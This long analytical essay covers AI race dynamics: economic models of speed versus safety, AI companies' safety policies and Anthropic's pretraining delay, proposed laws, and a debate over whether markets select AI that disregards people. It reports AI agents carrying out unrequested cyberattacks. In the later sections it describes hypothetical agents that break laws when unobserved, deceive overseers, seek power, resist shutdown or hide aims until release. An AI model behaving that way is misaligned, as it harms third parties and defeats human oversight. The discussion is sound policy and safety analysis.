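For example, if consumers gain 4 and the possible harm is 50, the firm should pay 10. It receives a fifth of the total benefit, so it should bear a fifth of the harm. This makes the two firms' joint interests match society's, but each firm still wants to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also favour policies that reduce the advantage of being first and encourage more varied designs. If those policies fall short, they favour direct rules on release.

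The model suits faulty products better than an AI takeover, because it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe.

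Their main result is that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

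Suppose, using invented numbers, that building AGI safely is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, doom is worth −20 to each firm, and the chance of doom is 40 per cent whoever wins. AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to the firm that builds it, so neither firm would start alone. But if a rival is already racing, a firm expects −8 if it stays out and −5 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so it joins.

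*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that each side in an AI race may want to race only if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In that case, a promise that both sides could verify would be enough to stop them. An agreement would be easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, but still hard to reach if neither side can tell what the other is doing.

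Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that restricting firms' resources can backfire. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but more likely once the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Limits on computing power are therefore more promising in a crowded industry than in one with two or three firms. Mergers, credible commitments to go slowly and a cautious public project can also help, but only under some conditions.

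### How much of the race is about the prize

Developers may race because they want to beat each other, or because each bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives. In its model, the race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and delay gives safety research time to catch up.

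A lab accepts another month of delay if that removes enough danger. Labs that decide together need it to remove only r, the monthly cost of receiving profits later. For each of N labs racing separately, the delay must remove at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The factor N appears in the first term because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the figure for labs that cooperate.

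| Situation | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 15 | 81 |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75 |
| Two labs racing | 28 | 53 |
| Three labs, each counting all the danger it adds | 37 | 33 |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 | 12 |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6 |

Removing the prize lowers the risk much more than making each lab count all the danger it adds. However, the two motives multiply each other, so each one's share of the extra risk depends on which Gan removes first. The prize accounts for 91 per cent in one order and 39 per cent in the other.

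These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, and sets κ to produce that share. The model can show that a prize would explain such a race, but not that the real race is this fast or dangerous.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that other companies will follow if one slows down. When a lab in an evenly matched race of N labs holds back slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would have without winning. With two labs, this condition is always met. With three labs, the prize must be more than 3 times as large, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

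### When danger makes firms more careful

In the models so far, developers choose a strategy once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only once the leading AI is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

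Let h be the effective danger of racing, a single number that summarises how risky the race is. What the firms do depends on h:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), they race;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety;
- above (1 − g)α, they can keep pace with safety, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range, both firms would rather keep pace with safety, but neither can safely slow down if it expects the other to race. A more dangerous technology can therefore make self-interested firms more cautious. Faster safety research also helps, because it reduces the benefit of racing.

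*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the first to finish gains lasting dominance. Both sides face the same catastrophe whoever finishes first, so the danger doesn't affect either side's choice to race, and making it worse deters neither. This conclusion depends on whether holding back reduces the danger. Two firms that slow down together make a disaster less likely, but a country that slows down alone may only let its rival create the same danger.

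Fudenberg and Koh also find that information about rivals can help keep firms careful, nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues conclude. If firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, one can build a lead before the other notices. In the middle range, when the danger also stays below a certain ceiling, caution lasts only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to choose less, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that speeds up by racing too, and this threat keeps both careful. AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether openness helps.

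### What the results depend on

The table sets out the main assumptions of the five models.

| Model | What a developer gains by being ahead | Who bears a disaster | How safety slows a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The whole prize, though losers may get something | Every team equally | It lowers the team's score |
| Choi and colleagues | A larger share of the later market | The firm, through liability, and the public | Testing takes one period |
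| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The value of reaching AGI first | Everyone | It takes resources from speed |
| Gan | Better odds of winning a prize | Every lab | Delay gives safety research more time |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Higher profits at every moment | Both firms | Firms must wait for safety to catch up |

In these models, a race requires one developer's progress to hurt another, but it doesn't require the winner to take everything. Choi's firms can rush even when the loser still gets a fifth of the market, and Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line. In their model, the range where firms can get stuck in a race they would both rather leave has width (1 − g)β, which shrinks to zero as β approaches zero. In Armstrong's model, teams with no enmity choose complete safety. Winner-takes-all rewards strengthen the pressure to race, and the argument that a worse catastrophe deters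 nobody depends on such rewards much more than the race itself does.

Nor does a race require harm to outsiders. In a game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer that cuts corners risks only its own earnings. Two players choose safe or unsafe steps over about nine rounds, and unsafe steps are faster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, explains that the player who gets furthest wins the prize and that tied players split it. With a prize of 100, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each. If one switches to unsafe steps, it expects 121.6, provided it avoids a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Safety is therefore the better reply to a safe rival only if the risk of a setback is at least

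1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 51.5 per cent

Against an unsafe rival, a safe player has an expected payoff of 5.4, while an unsafe player expects 68 if it avoids a setback. Playing safe is then the better choice only if the risk of a setback is above about 92 per cent.

Developers who cooperate perfectly will still take too much risk if most of the victims are outsiders. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits, so when the danger is low, both may prefer to race even though the public would want them to slow down. Mergers and industry agreements can't solve that problem without liability or regulation. If the likely victims are customers, competition can improve safety, but only if those customers will pay for it. When seat belts were a $27 extra on Ford cars, only 2 per cent of buyers chose them.

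The assumption that safety slows progress is the most important of the three. If it didn't, Armstrong's teams would all choose complete safety, however much they hated losing. A small change to the model shows what a lower alignment tax would do. Let a team's score be c − ts, where t is the cost of complete safety. The same reasoning as before makes the leader's safety

s = d/(te), up to a maximum of 1

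With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, t = 1 gives the original 80 per cent chance of disaster. If complete safety set the leader back only a fifth as much, the leader could adopt all of it and the chance would fall to zero. Companies have measured only small setbacks from some safeguards, which is good news if the same is true of whatever would prevent a disaster.

However, developers may use some of the gain to go faster. Gan calculates that if safety research produced 25 per cent more knowledge and the three labs kept putting 50 per cent of their computing into capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But each lab would respond by raising that share to 61 per cent, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

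## How companies and governments have responded to the pressure

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety policies that set out the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will then require. In 2025 and 2026 two of the largest companies rewrote their policies so that some promises depend on what rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its riskier models need. Under the revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the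 clause.

These conditions rule out dropping all safeguards, but they let the least careful company determine how far the others may lower theirs. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 and still be more careful than the rival. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet, because criminals can already use the rival's model and a second dangerous model adds less risk.

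The 14 May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. The company replaced this stricter pledge on 24 February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

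Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition in its announcement, explaining that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A report by the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

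The new policy still contains some commitments about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, and delay if necessary |
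| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

OpenAI's clause lets it do less when a rival is careless, whereas these commitments require Anthropic to do more when its rivals are careful or far behind. The commitments don't cover a close race with one careless rival, which is where the race models predict serious danger. The second commitment requires strong evidence about every rival, so one secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too, but it did not promise to.

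These changes are good evidence that companies expect caution to put them at a disadvantage, but weaker evidence that it already has. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It had also introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It therefore loosened its pledge because of a disadvantage it might face later.

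Competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few had done so, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. Amodei stands to benefit from this account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

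Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws rivals into two races, one towards better safety and the other towards superintelligence. He believes that even the safest company's precautions are far from adequate. If he is right, the safety race doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence.

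### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Amodei took up the idea in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps on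 its own.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

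*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own use of one model. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for capability research.

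Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

Some readers suspected that the delay was not a real sacrifice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. But a company gains little by moving 100 capability specialists to other work for show, and another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

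### What one company's delay can achieve

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks of delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its research. By itself, it doesn't show that rivals would cancel out a longer or broader pause. It also doesn't account for the purpose of the delay, which was security work. Six more weeks of that work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

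The 14-day wait before using new models for research should have a larger effect, because it applies to every new frontier model and the delays add up. They add up slowly because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table shows its results beside Lifland's.

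| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
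| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates are very uncertain, and those for waiting periods assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. Even the 60 to 90 days he recommends for legislation would fall well short of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

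Rivals put a further limit on what a company can achieve alone. Suppose the leading company would reach some dangerous capability on day T₁ and the next company on day T₂. If the leader sets its own progress back by x days and the other company doesn't react, the world gets there later by

the smaller of x and T₂ − T₁

If the leading company is 90 days ahead, a setback of 42 days postpones the capability by 42 days, but stopping for a year postpones it by only 90 days. A company that isn't in the lead postpones nothing by stopping. The same applies to countries. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so an American pause that China ignored could gain a year at most. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap between the best public models and the best downloadable Chinese one at only about three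 months.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used this limit to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter argued that if a fast but careful company has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence safely, and the others have 60 per cent, the careful company makes a disaster more likely by dropping out. The argument holds if those figures are right, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them will stop.

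### Whether caution has lost customers

It is too early to tell whether the November delay lost Anthropic any customers, because the delayed model was not yet on sale and Rojas reports that the existing models remained available. The first commercial test will come when the next model arrives late and customers can compare it with what OpenAI and Google have released in the meantime. If one LessWrong commenter is right that safety problems had recently slowed OpenAI by about the same amount, the delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks relative to OpenAI.

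Investors, at least, were not alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence about sales, but investors who expected the delay to ruin the company would have sold.

Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei said the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

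Anthropic's caution lost it some of its lead, as the competition claim predicts, but the company remained among the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also remained competitive after losing some hacking skill. Nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have sold if it had released Mythos in February. Its caution had not made it slow, either. In early November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Companies have so far shown that they can survive modest losses, but this is weak evidence about whether they could survive a year-long pause.

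### Making every rival pay

A rule can remove the disadvantage of caution by requiring the same precautions of every company. Suppose one company is eight weeks ahead of another. If it alone spends six weeks on extra tests, its lead falls to two weeks, but if the law requires both to spend six weeks, it stays eight weeks ahead. However, a rule does this only for the precautions it covers and the companies it can reach.

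American states have begun by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state had required when the governor signed it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

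These laws place the burden of openness equally on competitors. Without them, a company that admits an accident looks worse than a rival that hides one. Audits add a fee and some inconvenience for every large developer, and make it harder for a company to win credit for precautions it doesn't take. The most expensive precautions remain largely voluntary, because a company can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements, and keeps its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

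A small company can fall outside New York's law even if its models are as capable as a large company's. States also have little power over a foreign developer that has no office or sales in the country and publishes its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer may never receive a report of an incident.

### Federal proposals

Congress could make all AI companies share a much larger burden equally, the time spent waiting before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals pending on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

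- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. It would mainly equalise the cost of evaluation, along with the risk that the government blocks a model.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Every developer it covered would have to wait for permission, so none could gain by skipping the tests.
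- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A rule that covers only release could still let a company use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well. He also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Lifland supports waiting periods but prefers limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, partly because nobody can yet judge reliably whether a particular model is safe enough.

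Unlike a fixed delay, liability costs a careless company more on average than a careful one, provided that victims can prove who harmed them and the company can pay. It would do little to deter a company from risking a disaster large enough to bankrupt it or destroy the courts. Amodei argues that companies need both regulation and liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent than Amodei's essay. The company's draft bill, leaked in October 2026, was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), thought the bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to demand more.

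The proposals may not become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

Even a strict federal law would leave a foreign developer free to train whatever it liked in its own country. The government could try to keep the developer's products out of the American market, but anyone could still download open weights. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports. Such controls slow Chinese companies down, which gives American companies more time to be careful before the Chinese companies catch up, but they don't make Chinese companies do any safety work themselves.

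### Tax credits for safety research

Governments could also pay companies to be careful. In *Racing to Safety*, the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. The companies keep most of the rewards from more powerful systems, while the public bears most of the danger. The article proposes a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers to buy secure products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety.

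The main advantage of a credit is political. It helps American companies without handicapping them against foreign ones, so it avoids the objection that regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. A credit would reduce the cost of safety research, but companies that do the research would still spend more than those that don't. If the government refunded 30 per cent of a $100 million safety programme, the careful company would still pay $70 million more than a rival without one.

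A tax credit for research salaries also cannot restore lost time, so it would not have helped Anthropic much if the company's main loss from holding back Mythos was part of its lead. Companies could also relabel ordinary product work as safety research, since much of that work makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. A developer that pays no American tax would have no reason to take part, and one that preferred speed could decline the money.

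### A treaty

Only an international agreement could let American and Chinese developers delay for long without either side falling behind. Such an agreement could limit both countries' largest training runs, but each country would have to be able to check that the other was complying, which Amodei's essays treat as a serious difficulty. The evaluators he wants inside companies would be a start, but they could not find a secret government project. Meanwhile, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

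Countries that didn't sign a treaty could still train their own models, and companies might move there. Limits on chips would make this harder, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them. A treaty could stop companies in countries that signed from publishing the weights of stronger models, but it could not recall weights that people already had.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how urgently governments need such an agreement. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He believes a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious,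 and try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

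## Whether markets select AI designs that disregard people

Customers' choices can make AI systems more careless of people even if no developer intends it. A model that sells well stays on the market, its developer builds the next version from it, and rivals copy whatever made it popular. If disregard for people helps models sell, it will spread.

### Natural selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that markets are likely to select AI designs that disregard people. He starts from the premise that natural selection doesn't need genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin had reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

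Web browsers meet all three conditions. They differed in speed and features, each release kept much of the one before, and users moved to those that worked best. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product.

AI development meets the conditions too. Companies adapt models to many jobs, build new ones with the data and methods behind old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects the process to speed up greatly if AIs begin to design their successors, because an AI generation might take minutes rather than the decades a human generation takes.

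Suppose two companies use the same AI agent under different limits. One tells it "don't break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit a crime when that would be profitable and nobody would notice. It may seldom do so, but if it judges the risks well it will earn more over time, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks thinks similar advantages will go to agents that deceive their overseers, gather power or make themselves hard to switch off.

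He calls such agents selfish in a sense borrowed from biology. An agent is selfish if its behaviour helps its own design spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Software that takes over somebody's job counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. This selfishness is closer to indifference than to a wish to dominate.

### The Price equation

George Price published a general equation for this kind of change in 1970. Let z measure some trait of a design, and let w be the number of copies the design leaves in the next generation. Then

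w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

A bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if designs with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The last term covers changes in the trait between a design and its copies, and gives more weight to designs that leave more copies.

Suppose half of all agents obey the law (z = 1) and the other half only avoid getting caught (z = 0). For every ten strict agents in use this year, companies will use ten next year, and for every ten lax ones they will use twelve. The average w is 1.1, and

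Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 1 × 1) − (1.1 × 0.5) = −0.05

If every copy is exact, the last term is zero. The strict share then falls by 0.05/1.1, from 50 to about 45.5 per cent. After twelve years it is about 10 per cent, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

Developers can reverse this through the last term. If they retrain one in ten of the new lax agents to obey the law, that term is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. This outweighs the −0.05, and the strict share rises to 50.9 per cent. If they retrain one in ten every year, the strict share levels off at 60 per cent. To get rid of lax agents, they would have to retrain at least one in six each year.

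The equation holds for any population, so it can't show by itself that AIs will become more selfish. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about which designs will be copied more and how much developers will correct them.

### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours, and people who help strangers. Hendrycks reviews biologists' explanations for such behaviour and argues that most of the mechanisms they describe would lead AIs to help one another but not people.

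Some animals help others because they can expect help in return, and people also help to earn a good reputation. Both motives depend on the other side having something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens because they gain little from it, and Hendrycks expects AIs far more capable than people to gain just as little from cooperating with us.

Animals also help their relatives. Biologists write the condition for this as

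rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely related they are. For full siblings r is a half, so a gene for helping them can spread if the help is worth more than twice what it costs. Two copies of one model have an r close to 1. An AI and a person have an r of about 0, so no benefit to the person would be large enough.

Groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats, as Darwin suggested about human tribes. But a group of AIs would have no reason to include people who slowed it down. Cooperation within a group also often goes with cruelty to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

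A clever enough AI might reason its way to morality, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, they are good for people, and the AI acts on them. An AI trying to maximise the happiness of all sentient beings might conclude that machines could be happier than people in the same space.

The point about reciprocity is the most serious, and it is an evolutionary version of the problem of what people could sell to a superintelligence. The point about kinship is less worrying than it sounds. Dogs aren't closely related to people, but most are friendly because people chose which ones to breed.

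### Breeding and wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on dog breeding. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

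Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His three conditions cover both deliberate and blind selection, but his conclusion about selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition today's AIs are domesticated. GPT-5, for example, exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 produced it by competing in the wild.

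Changes to AI systems are also less random than changes in nature. Wild species evolve mostly through small accidental variations, whereas engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change and can redesign a system from scratch. A wild animal inherits only from its parents, while AI companies borrow ideas from one another and some publish whole models. Boudry and Friederich argue that this sharing tangles the separate lines of descent that natural selection works on. This is only limited reassurance, because a harmful but profitable practice can spread between companies as easily as a safety method.

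Hendrycks had anticipated part of the reply. He argued that it makes little difference whether the selection is called natural or artificial, because developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. They are in the position of a breeder who must sell fighting dogs to stay in business and so has little freedom to breed gentle ones.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". They mention dogs bred to be vicious towards everyone except their owner, and AIs that an army might select for killing. Such a dog suits its owner but endangers other people, who had no say in its breeding. Their warning brings them closer to Hendrycks than the argument over definitions suggests.

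An AI might also deceive its developers by behaving well until they released it. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the aims came from. Natural selection could explain them only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They may be right that a drive for power is unlikely to build up unnoticed, but disregard for outsiders could do so more easily, because it needs no hidden plan and developers may not be testing for it.

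### Aircraft and reactors

Some dangerous technologies have become safer under competition. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which competed for decades while flying became much safer. Passengers care about safety, so an airline that neglects it can lose their trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and led to expensive settlements that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.

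An airline's customers are on the plane, so they have an obvious reason to care about its safety. Market pressure is less likely to make nuclear reactors safe, because the people most at risk live nearby and may buy their electricity from someone else, and households can't tell whether their power came from a careful plant. The neighbours therefore need legal protection. Boudry and Friederich themselves make the lesson conditional on factors such as customers' preferences, strict regulation and liability.

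They also admit that AI will be harder to regulate. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could do harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also don't fully understand how their models work. But breeders produced tame animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes, although breeding also led to accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

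Hendrycks finds the history of AI less encouraging. In his view, developers have repeatedly given up transparency to gain performance, and opacity was an unintended side effect of abilities that people wanted. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned by playing against itself and could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but people understood far less about how it chose its moves.

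### AIs that reproduce without people

Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for AIs to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, because nobody would be selecting them for docility. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, and they think many generations of it could produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. Being able to plan wouldn't give the AIs any reason to plan for people's benefit.

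In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI that can evolve may appear soon. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that the world is further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

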